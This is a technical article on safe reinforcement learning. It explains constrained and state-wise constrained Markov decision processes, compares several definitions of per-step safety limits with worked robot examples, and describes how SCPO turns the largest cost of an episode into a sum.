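# State-wise constrained Markov decision processes and state-wise constrained policy optimization

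## Reinforcement learning with a budget on total cost

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total score. A robot trained this way can score well and still hit somebody on the way to its goal. Safe reinforcement learning, a subfield, therefore often adds a second number, the cost, which measures how far each move breaks a safety rule. The usual model, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), sets a budget for the total cost that the agent runs up, on average, over a whole attempt at its task. A stricter model, the state-wise constrained Markov decision process (SCMDP), caps the cost of every step. State-wise constrained policy optimization (SCPO), a training method from 2023, is meant to produce behaviour that respects such a cap. The SCMDP and SCPO both reuse the vocabulary of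 the CMDP.

### A robot, a goal and some hazard zones

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a small robot that can turn and drive forwards or backwards has to reach a green circle on a flat floor. Other circles on the floor are hazard zones. The robot can drive through them, but each step inside one incurs a cost of 1. Safety Gym reshuffles the layout before every attempt, so memorizing one route does not help.

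A state $s$ is a complete description of the world at one moment. Here it consists of the robot's position, heading and speed, and the positions of the goal and the hazards. An action $a$ is what the robot does next, such as turning slightly and pushing forwards. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, which gives the Markov decision process (MDP) its name. An MDP consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ that assigns a number to each transition. Here the robot earns a small reward for each bit of progress towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it.

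A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. One run from a starting state to the end is called an episode, or trajectory, $\tau$. Its steps are numbered from 0 to $H$, where $H$ is the horizon, so an episode has $H+1$ steps.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the basic concepts of reinforcement learning, describes two common ways to total the reward of an episode. The first adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps. The second sums the rewards over an endless episode, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Discounting keeps the endless sum finite and expresses a preference for earlier rewards. Practitioners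 often optimize the plain sum but still use a discount factor when they estimate values.

Since the world and the policy both involve chance, the agent maximizes an expected total, $J(\pi)$. Three further quantities break that total down by state and action. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

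$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Suppose the robot is at a fork where driving straight through a hazard zone has an expected total reward of 10 and a longer detour has an expected total reward of 6. If the current policy picks each with probability one half, the value of the fork is 8, and the advantages are +2 for driving straight and −2 for the detour. Costs work the same way. If driving straight has an expected total cost of 5 and the detour has none, the cost value of the fork is 2.5, and the cost advantages are +2.5 for driving straight and −2.5 for the detour. With a fixed horizon, all these numbers also depend on the time left, because a robot with three steps left in its episode has less time to collect reward or incur cost than one with three hundred.

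### Why a penalty does not fix a safety level

Training the robot on $R - \lambda C$, the reward minus the cost times a weight $\lambda$, can make it careful, but it doesn't let the designer specify how much cost is acceptable. The weight only sets an exchange rate between reward and cost. At the fork, the straight route is worth $10 - 5\lambda$ and the detour 6, so the two are equal at $\lambda = 0.8$. With any smaller weight, the best policy always drives through the hazard, and with any larger one it always takes the detour. If the designer would accept an average cost of 2, the best policy would drive straight 40% of the time, for an average reward of 7.6. No weight makes that the only best policy, since at 0.8 all mixtures of the two routes score the same.

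The break-even point is also hard to know in advance. We could calculate it here because the example gave all four numbers, but a designer who had those numbers would have little need for reinforcement learning. Ray and colleagues point out that, in general, a designer cannot translate a desired safety level into the right weight before running the learning algorithm. A weight that is too small produces an unsafe robot, while one that is too large may prevent the robot from learning anything. They add that a fixed weight does not meet a requirement for safe behaviour during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy.

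Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed how abrupt the switch can be in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned reward but incurred massive costs. With a weight of 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. They tried only one other weight, 50, so a usable value may well lie between 1 and 5. Even so, the outcome is very sensitive to the weight, which is a problem because testing each value requires a training run.

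Sometimes no weight works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that patrols two regions with a neutral region between them. From the neutral region it must enter one of the two, and from either of those it can stay or go back. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each patrolled region and otherwise as much time as possible in the neutral one. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability in every region solves the problem exactly. The corresponding weighted reward gives 1 for each step in the neutral region and $\lambda$ for each step in a patrolled one.

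- If $\lambda$ is above 1, the robot earns most by parking in one region forever.
- If $\lambda$ is below 1, it earns most by returning to the neutral region at every second step. That leaves half its time for two regions that need two thirds between them.
- If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every policy earns the same, including the useless ones.

Giving the two regions different weights only makes the robot neglect the one with the lower weight.

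Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same complaint about deep learning as a whole. In one example, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and a systematic search over penalty weights took seven complete training runs to meet that requirement. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 weights tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought the average within a percentage point of the target, though they concede that a finer search might well find one that does. Neither experiment involves reinforcement learning, so they support the general mechanism but not any particular claim about robots. Their argument about accountability does apply to reinforcement learning, because raising a stated safety limit visibly relaxes the rule, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks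 like hyperparameter tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for soft preferences, where no clear threshold exists. For example, a penalty works well if the robot should merely prefer smooth routes to jerky ones.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The CMDP keeps reward and cost apart. A cost function $C(s,a,s')$ assigns each transition a number, just as the reward function does, and the designer sets a budget $d$. The problem is then

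$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \le d .$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected discounted total cost is at most $d$. A task can have several cost functions, each with its own budget. For episodes of fixed length, one can drop the discount and sum from step 0 to step $H$, as Ray and colleagues do in their benchmark. In the fork example, setting the budget to 2 directly specifies the policy that no penalty weight could single out.

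The CMDP predates its use in safe learning. Mathematicians introduced MDPs in the 1950s, and constraints are a natural addition when several users share a resource. For example, a telecommunications network that carries voice, files and video has to balance delay, throughput and power consumption. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the framework to work that Eitan Altman published in 1999. The framework suited reinforcement learning because a cost has the same mathematical form as a reward, so value functions, advantages and gradients all carry over. Achiam and colleagues used this similarity in 2017 to train neural-network policies under a budget, with a bound on how far each update can exceed it. In 2019, Ray and colleagues called the CMDP the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies satisfy the constraints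 and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. They also supplied a shared benchmark, which probably helped the model spread as much as any theorem did.

A small CMDP with known transition probabilities is not hard to solve. Let $x(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in $x$, so the problem becomes a linear program, which existing solvers handle efficiently. The best policy may have to randomize, as it does at the fork.

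Larger problems need other methods, and a popular one brings back the penalty with an adjustable weight. The algorithm trains on $R - \lambda C$, raising $\lambda$ while the measured cost is above the budget and lowering it while the cost is below. The designer now chooses $d$, and the algorithm searches for $\lambda$, known as a Lagrange multiplier, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as the "price" of violating the constraint. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, behaviour generated while the multiplier keeps changing meets the constraints in the long run and comes close to the best reward. If the process is stopped, however, the policy at that moment may not be a good one. The patrol example therefore still causes trouble. At the fork, the multiplier would hover around 0.8 and the robot would switch between always driving straight and always taking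 the detour, so that only its average behaviour over time would be right.

A more basic objection is that somebody still has to write the cost function. If it leaves out a danger, the agent can stay within its budget and still do harm, so critics hold that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that a designer can learn cost functions from human data just as well as reward functions. They also conjecture that prohibitions transfer better between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. That seems plausible, but they do not test it.

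### What a total cannot tell apart

Even with a perfect cost function, a budget on the sum does not control how the cost is spread across steps. Suppose the cost of a step is now the number of centimetres by which the robot intrudes into a hazard zone, and two episodes each last ten steps, so $H = 9$.

| Episode | Costs at steps 0 to 9 | Total | Discounted total ($\gamma = 0.9$) | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
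| Flat | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 6.51 | 1 |
| Spike | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 3.87 | 10 |

In the first episode, the robot stays just inside the edge of a zone the whole time. In the second, it stays outside for nine steps and then drives deep into the zone. A budget of 10 on the plain sum admits both episodes, and no other budget could separate them because their sums are equal. Yet if something fragile stands five centimetres inside the edge, only the second robot hits it. Discounting makes the problem worse because it gives the late spike a lower total cost than the harmless first episode. A discounted budget of 5 would reject the first episode and admit the second.

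The constraint also applies only to the expected total cost, so individual episodes can exceed the budget. With a budget of 10, for example, a policy satisfies the constraint if nine in ten episodes have a total cost of 0 and one in ten has a total cost of 100, because the average is 10.

If costs are never negative, setting the budget on the expected total cost to zero forces the cost of practically every step to zero. But Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a tight bound can severely reduce the reward. A zero budget also rules out small costs that the designer would accept at any step.

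Limiting the total is appropriate for many purposes. Fuel use, wear and radiation exposure add up, and it matters little at which step they accrue. Gu and colleagues find that most CMDP methods work with cumulative cost. They consider it natural to judge a whole trajectory in some applications, such as robot motion planning and resource allocation.

Other rules have to hold at each moment. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A self-driving car must not collide with anything, and whether it is colliding depends on where it and the other cars are now, not on how it drove earlier. A robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. If it lets go too early, the glass breaks, and careful handling afterwards can't undo that. Kushwaha and colleagues add the torque limits of robot arms, where exceeding a limit even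 once can permanently damage the hardware. A budget on total cost allows such an event if the costs in the rest of the episode are low enough. The SCMDP keeps the cost functions of the CMDP but applies the limit to each transition separately.

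## What it means for a constraint to hold at every state

The SCMDP caps the cost of each transition, but that cost is usually random because the policy may pick different actions in the same state, the environment may respond differently to the same action, and episodes may start in different states. A rule that the cost must stay at or below a limit $w$ at every step must therefore also specify how it treats this randomness. Researchers have specified this in at least five ways and called all of them "state-wise".

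### Five readings of one word

Let $C_t$ be the cost of the transition at step $t$. The maximum state-wise cost, $C_{\max}$, is the largest of the costs $C_0, \dots, C_H$ in one episode. Both $C_t$ and $C_{\max}$ vary from episode to episode.

| Name | Condition on the policy |
|---|---|
| Hard limit | $P(C_{\max} \le w) = 1$ |
| Per-step expected limit | $\mathbb{E}[C_t] \le w$ for every $t$ from 0 to $H$ |
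| Expected-maximum limit | $\mathbb{E}[C_{\max}] \le w$ |
| Probability limit | $P(C_{\max} \le w) \ge p$ |
| Per-start budget | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t \,\middle\vert\, s_0 = s\right] \le d$ for every starting state $s$ from which some policy can achieve it |

Zhao and colleagues use the hard limit to define the SCMDP in their 2023 survey. An acceptable policy keeps the cost of every transition at or below $w$ in every episode it can produce. The limit covers only transitions the policy can reach, so a policy may satisfy it even if it would drive dangerously from a state it never visits. A task with several cost functions has a separate limit for each, but one cost function is enough to show the differences.

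*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SCPO, uses the same name and also describes the constraint as "hard", but its formula puts an expectation around the cost. Taken alone, the formula could also mean an average over the steps of an episode. An appendix clarifies it with a separate constraint for each step, so the expected cost of the first transition must be at most $w$, as must that of the second, and so on. This is the per-step expected limit, which allows a step to cost far more than $w$ in some episodes if it costs little enough in the others. A page later, the paper switches to the expected maximum, which is the quantity SCPO actually limits.

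In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) return to the hard limit when they define the SCMDP, but they consider it impractical to enforce because the distribution of $C_{\max}$ may have no upper bound. For example, policies for continuous control often draw each action from a normal distribution, which gives even extreme actions some small probability. They therefore relax the hard limit to a probability limit, where the user chooses $p$. All three papers come from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University, which makes the changes of definition easy to miss.

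The introduction to the 2024 paper describes a high probability of safety "for each state", but the paper's formula bounds the probability that the whole episode stays within the limit. The second guarantee is much stronger. A policy that respects the limit with probability 0.9 at each of ten independent steps completes the episode without a violation only about 35% of the time. The two guarantees are equivalent at $p = 1$, because finitely many events that each have probability 1 also happen together with probability 1.

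Unlike the other four, the per-start budget doesn't limit single steps. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) defines a state as safe under a policy if the expected discounted total cost from that state onwards is at most $d$. Its "statewise safety constraint" requires this for every possible starting state, except those from which no policy can achieve it. "Statewise" here refers to where the episode begins. In the SCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues nevertheless list the feasible actor-critic method as an earlier one with a guarantee of state-wise safety, as if the term had the same meaning in both papers.

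### Three policies

For the robot from the previous section, the cost is the number of centimetres by which it intrudes into a hazard zone. An episode has ten steps and the limit is $w = 0.6$. Policy A intrudes by 0.1 cm at every step. Policy B stays outside the zone except at the seventh step, where it intrudes by 5 cm with probability 0.1. Policy C intrudes by 1 cm at each step with probability 0.1, independently of the other steps.

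| Policy | Highest expected cost of any step | Expected maximum | Probability of staying within 0.6 throughout | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.0 |

For B, only one step can have a cost, so the expected maximum is $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. For C, the maximum is 1 if the robot intrudes at least once and 0 otherwise, so the expected maximum equals the probability of at least one intrusion, which is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$.

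All three policies meet the per-step expected limit, A and B meet the expected-maximum limit, and only A meets the hard limit. If something fragile stands five centimetres inside the zone, B hits it in one episode out of ten and still meets the expected-maximum limit, which is the one SCPO uses. C fails that limit even though it never gets near the object, which is reasonable because it breaks the hard limit in almost two thirds of its episodes. The expected maximum therefore still allows a severe violation if it is rare enough, much as the total does. A designer who regards a 5 cm intrusion as a catastrophe has to give it a much higher cost than 5 or choose a different constraint.

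The last column shows how these policies fare in an ordinary CMDP, which limits the expected total. Any budget that admits A also admits B and C. A budget of 0.6 admits B, the only policy that can break something, and excludes A and C.

### Which readings imply which

In every episode, the cost of any given step is at most the largest cost, so $C_t \le C_{\max}$. Taking expectations on both sides preserves the inequality. And a random number that never exceeds $w$ cannot have an expectation above $w$. Together these two facts give

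$$\max_t \mathbb{E}[C_t] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[C_{\max}] \;\le\; \text{the highest value that } C_{\max} \text{ can take},$$

ignoring values of probability zero. The per-step expected limit caps the first quantity at $w$, the expected-maximum limit caps the second, and the hard limit caps the third. The hard limit therefore implies the expected-maximum limit, which in turn implies the per-step expected limit. Neither implication runs the other way: B meets the expected-maximum limit without meeting the hard one, and C meets the per-step expected limit without meeting the expected-maximum one.

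The gap between the two expectations grows with the length of the episode. If costs are never negative, the largest cost is at most the sum of all the costs, so

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\max}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{H} \mathbb{E}[C_t] \;\le\; (H+1)\,\max_t \mathbb{E}[C_t].$$

The factor $H+1$ cannot be made smaller. Consider a policy that incurs a cost of 1 exactly once per episode, at a step chosen uniformly at random from the ten. Each step has an expected cost of 0.1, but the maximum is always 1, ten times as large. A designer can guarantee an expected maximum of at most $w$ by holding each step's expected cost to $w/(H+1)$. With ten steps and $w = 0.6$, the limit is 0.06 per step, which already rules out the harmless policy A. With a thousand steps, the limit is 0.0006.

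The expected-maximum problem is stricter than the per-step expected one, although the SCPO paper by Zhao and colleagues presents it as a rewriting. The paper describes capping the largest violation as equivalent to enforcing safety at every step, which is true within a single episode, since the largest cost is at most $w$ exactly when all the costs are. The equivalence fails in expectation because the expected maximum can exceed the largest per-step expectation. Every policy that solves the new problem still satisfies the old constraint, but the reward may be lower because the new problem excludes policies such as C that the stated definition allows.

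They switch to the expected maximum because a separate constraint for every step makes the problem intractable. They estimate that, even if everything were linear, the fastest known algorithm would need time roughly proportional to $(n + H)^{2.37}$, where $n$ is the number of policy parameters. That estimate is for an exact solution, which nobody attempts with neural networks. Their policies have thousands of parameters, so $n$ may contribute more to the estimate than $H$ does. A stronger argument for the expected maximum may be that it replaces a long list of constraints with a single number that an algorithm can estimate from sampled episodes.

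### Where the probability limit fits

The hard limit implies the probability limit for every $p$, and the two are equivalent when $p = 1$. Neither the probability limit nor the expected-maximum limit implies the other.

Suppose a policy has a largest cost of 0.605 in 99 episodes out of 100 and a largest cost of 0 in the remaining one. Its expected maximum is about 0.599, so it meets the expected-maximum limit of 0.6 while breaking the underlying rule 99% of the time. The violations are tiny here, and they have to be. For non-negative costs, Markov's inequality gives

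$$P(C_{\max} \ge x) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C_{\max}]}{x} \;\le\; \frac{w}{x}.$$

If a policy meets the expected-maximum limit $w$, its maximum cost can reach ten times that limit in at most one episode out of ten. For a cost $x$ only just above $w$, the bound on the probability of reaching $x$ is close to 1, so it is almost no use to the designer.

Conversely, if policy B's intrusion were 5,000 cm instead of 5 cm, the probability of staying within the limit would still be 0.9, but the expected maximum would rise from 0.5 to 500 cm. A probability limit controls how often violations occur but not how bad they are. Zhao and colleagues concede in the SCPO paper that their theory holds only in expectation and that a deployed policy can still violate the constraint. They add in the 2024 paper that violations could still be fairly frequent if their distribution has a long tail.

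### Back to the budget on the total

A policy that meets the per-step expected limit also satisfies a CMDP constraint with a budget of $w(1-\gamma^{H+1})/(1-\gamma)$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the steps are independent, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t C_t\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[C_t] \;\le\; w\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t = w\,\frac{1-\gamma^{H+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

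Without discounting, the budget becomes $(H+1)w$. Because the hard and expected-maximum limits both imply the per-step expected limit, they imply the same budget.

The converse is false. For ten steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 0.6$, the budget is 3.91. The spike episode from the previous section, which has zero cost for nine steps and a cost of 10 at the last, has a discounted total of 3.87. A policy that always produced this episode would meet the budget even though its cost at the last step is almost seventeen times the limit.

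A CMDP can express the hard limit exactly if the cost is replaced by the excess $\max(C_t - w, 0)$ and the budget on its expected total is set to zero. The excess is never negative, so its expected total can be zero only if every step stays within $w$ with probability 1. Positive costs up to $w$ are still allowed, unlike under a zero budget on the original cost. This construction supports the description of the SCMDP as a special type of CMDP in both the survey and the SCPO paper.

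This translation causes a problem for standard methods. Those with an adjustable penalty weight lower it only when the measured cost is below the budget. The expected total excess can never fall below its budget of zero, so the weight can only rise or stay where it is. More generally, no policy can keep the expected excess strictly below the budget, and some of the theory behind standard methods requires a policy that does.

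The per-start budget is close to the ordinary CMDP budget, but it doesn't average over starting states. Ma and colleagues prove that if, for each possible starting state, some policy can keep to the budget from there, then a policy that meets the per-start budget also meets the CMDP budget with the same $d$. The CMDP's expected total is the average of the totals from the individual starts, so if each total is at most $d$, the average is too. The reverse is false, because low totals from safe starts can keep the average within $d$ even when the total from a dangerous start exceeds it.

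They also derive, under convexity assumptions, that the best reward under the per-start budget is at least as high as under the CMDP budget. Where the first result applies, the two rewards must be equal, because removing policies from a set cannot raise the best reward in it.

With $d$ set to the budget above, the hard limit on single steps implies the per-start budget for every start that has positive probability, but the two limits on expectations do not. Suppose half of all episodes begin in an open area where the robot never intrudes, and half begin in a narrow passage where it intrudes by 1 cm at every step. The expected cost of each step and the expected maximum are both 0.5, so the policy meets both limits at $w = 0.6$. From the passage, however, the discounted total is 6.51, which exceeds the budget of 3.91. Conversely, a policy that produces the spike episode from every start meets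 the per-start budget but none of the limits on single steps. Protecting against both an unlucky start and a single bad step therefore requires more than either kind of constraint in expectation.

### Two cases in which the readings meet

If costs are never negative and the limit is $w = 0$, the hard, per-step expected and expected-maximum limits are equivalent. A non-negative cost whose expectation is zero is zero with probability 1. If the expected cost is zero at every step, all the costs in an episode are therefore zero together with probability 1, because an episode has finitely many steps. The per-step expected limit thus implies the hard limit. The hard limit implies the expected-maximum limit, which implies the per-step expected limit. A CMDP budget of zero on the same costs allows exactly the same policies.

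In their experiments on SCPO, Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero for every safe method. They attribute the weaker safety of several rival methods to limiting the discounted total cost, whereas SCPO limits the expected maximum. But when costs are non-negative and the limit is zero, the two constraints require the same behaviour. Any difference in the results must therefore come from how the algorithms approach that behaviour, such as how well they estimate costs or how cautiously they update the policy. The experiments cannot show that the expected maximum is a better definition of safety than the total.

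The readings also simplify if the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, as in the hazard zones of Safety Gym. The maximum is then 1 in an episode with at least one violation and 0 in an episode with none, so

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\max}] = P(\text{at least one violation in the episode}).$$

An expected-maximum limit of $w$ between 0 and 1 becomes a probability limit with $p = 1 - w$. The per-step expected limit bounds only the probability of a violation at each step separately, which is a weak guarantee over long episodes. If a policy violates the rule with probability 0.001 at each of a thousand independent steps, about 63% of its episodes contain a violation.

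With such costs, the meaning of $w$ also depends heavily on the reading. Suppose $w = 0.6$. As a hard limit, this forbids every violation, because a cost of 0 or 1 is at most 0.6 only if it is 0. As a limit on the expected maximum, it permits a violation in up to 60% of episodes.

### Seven formulations and the reductions between them

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers a wider range of constraints, examining which of seven common ones can replace others. In the notation used so far, where $w_t$ is a limit that may change from step to step, the seven problems are as follows.

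| Problem | Constraint | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t\gamma^t C_t] \le d$ | the CMDP budget |
| 2 | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(s_t\text{ unsafe})] \le d$ | a budget on visits to unsafe states |
| 3 | $P(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \le d$ | a joint chance constraint |
| 4 | $\mathbb{E}[C_t] \le w_t$ for every $t$ | the per-step expected limit |
| 5 | $P(\sum_t\gamma^t C_t \le d) = 1$ | a budget that holds in every episode |
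| 6 | $P(C_t \le w) = 1$ for every $t$ | the hard limit |
| 7 | $P(C_t \le w_t) = 1$ for every $t$ | a hard limit that may change over time |

A changing limit is useful, for example, when a car enters a road with a lower speed limit. Wachi and colleagues assume costs lie between 0 and 1, and their proofs require nonnegative costs.

They say one problem can be transformed into another if, for every constraint of the first kind, some constraint of the second kind allows exactly the same policies. Their main result is that Problems 1 and 2 can be transformed into Problem 4, and Problems 5 and 6 into Problem 7. Two of the four reductions are immediate. Problem 2 is Problem 1 with a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and Problem 6 is Problem 7 with a constant limit.

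The other two reductions turn a budget for the whole episode into a limit for each step, using the budget that is left. Let $\eta_0 = d$ and

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - C_t}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, the remaining budget is the original budget minus the costs so far, so a cost of 4 against a budget of 10 leaves 6. Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for the lower weight of later costs. The discounted total stays within $d$ exactly when $C_t \le \eta_t$ at every step. Since costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so an agent that is within the budget at the end was within it at every earlier step.

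Wachi and colleagues turn Problem 5 into an instance of Problem 7 by setting the limit at step $t$ to $\eta_t$. They turn Problem 1 into an instance of Problem 4 by taking expectations and setting $w_t = \mathbb{E}[\eta_t]$.

The algebra is right, but a designer cannot set the new limits as constants in advance, because the first depends on what has happened so far in the episode and the second depends on the policy under test. This conflicts with the paper's definitions, in which the limits are part of the problem. For example, a robot passes two junctions, one per step. At each it can take a shortcut with a cost of 1 or a detour with a cost of 0, and the first choice does not affect the second junction. A total budget of 1 allows the shortcut at either junction but not at both. Constant limits cannot reproduce that rule, because a limit that permits the shortcut at one junction permits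 it whatever the robot does at the other. Limits that permit each shortcut therefore permit both together. A new cost function would not help, because whether a step meets its limit would still depend only on the choice at that junction.

The reductions work if the designer adds the remaining budget to the state, because a constraint on a single step can then account for earlier costs. This is practical for Problem 5, since the agent can track the remaining budget during the episode. For Problem 1, the equivalence is better understood as holding for each policy separately than as a way to solve one problem with a method made for the other.

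Problem 3 needs an approximation. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

$$P(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \;\le\; \sum_t P(s_t \text{ is unsafe}) = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

Holding the expected number of unsafe steps to $d$ therefore keeps the probability of any unsafe step within $d$. Wachi and colleagues conclude that Problem 4 is a conservative approximation of Problem 3, meaning that it allows only policies that Problem 3 also allows. This conclusion fails if every step gets the same limit $d$ that Problem 3 sets for the whole episode, because Problem 4 is then the looser of the two. For example, if each intrusion counts as an unsafe state, each step under Policy C is unsafe with probability 0.1, but the episode contains an unsafe step with probability 0.65. Dividing $d$ by the number of steps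 restores the guarantee but also rules out some acceptable policies.

The survey's theorems treat two families separately. Constraints hold in expectation in Problems 1 to 4 and with certainty in Problems 5 to 7. The chain of inequalities above links the two families, since a policy that satisfies Problem 7 also satisfies Problem 4 with the same limits. Wachi and colleagues note that requiring certainty usually increases safety and reduces reward, and that the choice depends on the application. They also consider limits on single steps easier to handle than cumulative budgets, in theory and in practice. Zhao and colleagues gave nearly the opposite view as their reason for abandoning the per-step constraints.

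The expected maximum is not among the seven formulations. Wachi and colleagues classify SCPO as Problem 4, which matches the SCPO paper's definition of an SCMDP but not the constraint that the algorithm imposes. If the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, the algorithm's constraint is Problem 3, which they describe as so hard to solve directly that most earlier work relied on approximations or extra assumptions. SCPO tackles it by adding the largest cost so far to the state, much as the remaining budget is added here.

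## Turning the largest cost of an episode into a sum

Training methods for the CMDP require the cost of an episode to be a sum, so that a value function can add the cost of the next step to the expected cost of everything after it. The expected maximum cannot be split this way. In the SCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues instead track the largest cost so far and count a step only if it raises that number. They call this model the maximum Markov decision process (MMDP).

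### The running maximum and its increments

Let $M_t$ be the largest cost among the steps before step $t$, starting from $M_0 = 0$. The cost increment of step $t$ is

$$D_t = \max(C_t - M_t,\, 0).$$

If the step costs more than every earlier one, the increment is the difference. Otherwise it is zero. Either way, the new running maximum is $M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t$. Here is an episode of six steps:

| Step $t$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
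|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost $C_t$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Running maximum before the step, $M_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Increment $D_t$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The costs add up to 1.6, but the increments add up to 0.5, which is the largest cost. This works for any episode with non-negative costs. Each increment is the difference between two successive running maxima, so all the terms in between cancel:

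$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} D_t = \sum_{t=0}^{H} (M_{t+1} - M_t) = M_{H+1} - M_0 = C_{\max}.$$

Taking expectations on both sides gives

$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} D_t\right] = \mathbb{E}[C_{\max}].$$

The constraint $J_D(\pi) \le w$ therefore limits the expected maximum cost and has the form of a CMDP constraint, with the increments as the costs and $w$ as the budget. The reward is unchanged. A task with several cost functions needs a running maximum and a limit for each.

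The problem SCPO addresses is an ordinary finite-horizon CMDP with a larger state. Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that conventional CMDP techniques do not apply to the MMDP because the sum is finite and undiscounted and the constraint applies to every episode separately. But the benchmark by Ray and colleagues already used undiscounted sums over episodes of fixed length, and SCPO constrains only the expected sum.

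Adding the whole of $C_{\max}$ at the last step and nothing before would give the same $J_D$ and the same advantages. The value of a state would then be the expected final maximum, whereas with increments it is the expected final maximum minus $M_t$. Since $M_t$ is the same for every action available at that moment, it cancels in the difference between actions. But the increments put the cost at the step that caused it, which should make the cause easier to learn.

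Costs can be negative, for example if the designer defines the cost as minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, so that −3 means three centimetres of clearance. The SCPO paper sets the first increment equal to the first cost, whatever its sign. An episode with costs −3 and −1 then has increments −3 and 2, which correctly sum to the largest cost, −1. However, the paper also defines increments as never negative, so its convention is consistent only if the first cost is at least zero.

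Starting from $M_0 = 0$ without the special rule would give a sum of 0 for that episode, which changes the average over episodes. If half the episodes have a maximum of −5 and half have a maximum of 5, the expected maximum is 0 under the paper's convention and 2.5 under the alternative. The alternative looks safer, because ample clearance in one episode does not undo a collision in another. A designer can avoid the issue by adding the same constant to every cost and to the limit so that no cost is negative. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024), which trains agents to maximize the largest reward of an episode, points out that bounded rewards can always be made non-negative. The issue does not arise in the SCPO experiments, where the cost is either the depth of an intrusion or 1 for touching a pillar.

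### What the state has to contain

In the table above, a cost of 0.5 produces an increment of 0.3 at step 3 and 0 at step 4, though the robot might have made the same move both times. No function of the old state, the action and the new state can return both values for the same move, so the MMDP adds the running maximum $M$ to the state, which becomes $\hat{s} = (s, M)$. The Markov property still holds because the next running maximum depends only on the current one and the cost of the step.

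The best action can also depend on $M$. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a two-step problem whose objective is the smallest reward. If we convert the rewards to costs and shift them so that none is negative, the first step costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between a guaranteed cost of 1 and a gamble that costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 3 otherwise.

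| Running maximum | Expected maximum after the certain cost | Expected maximum after the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 |

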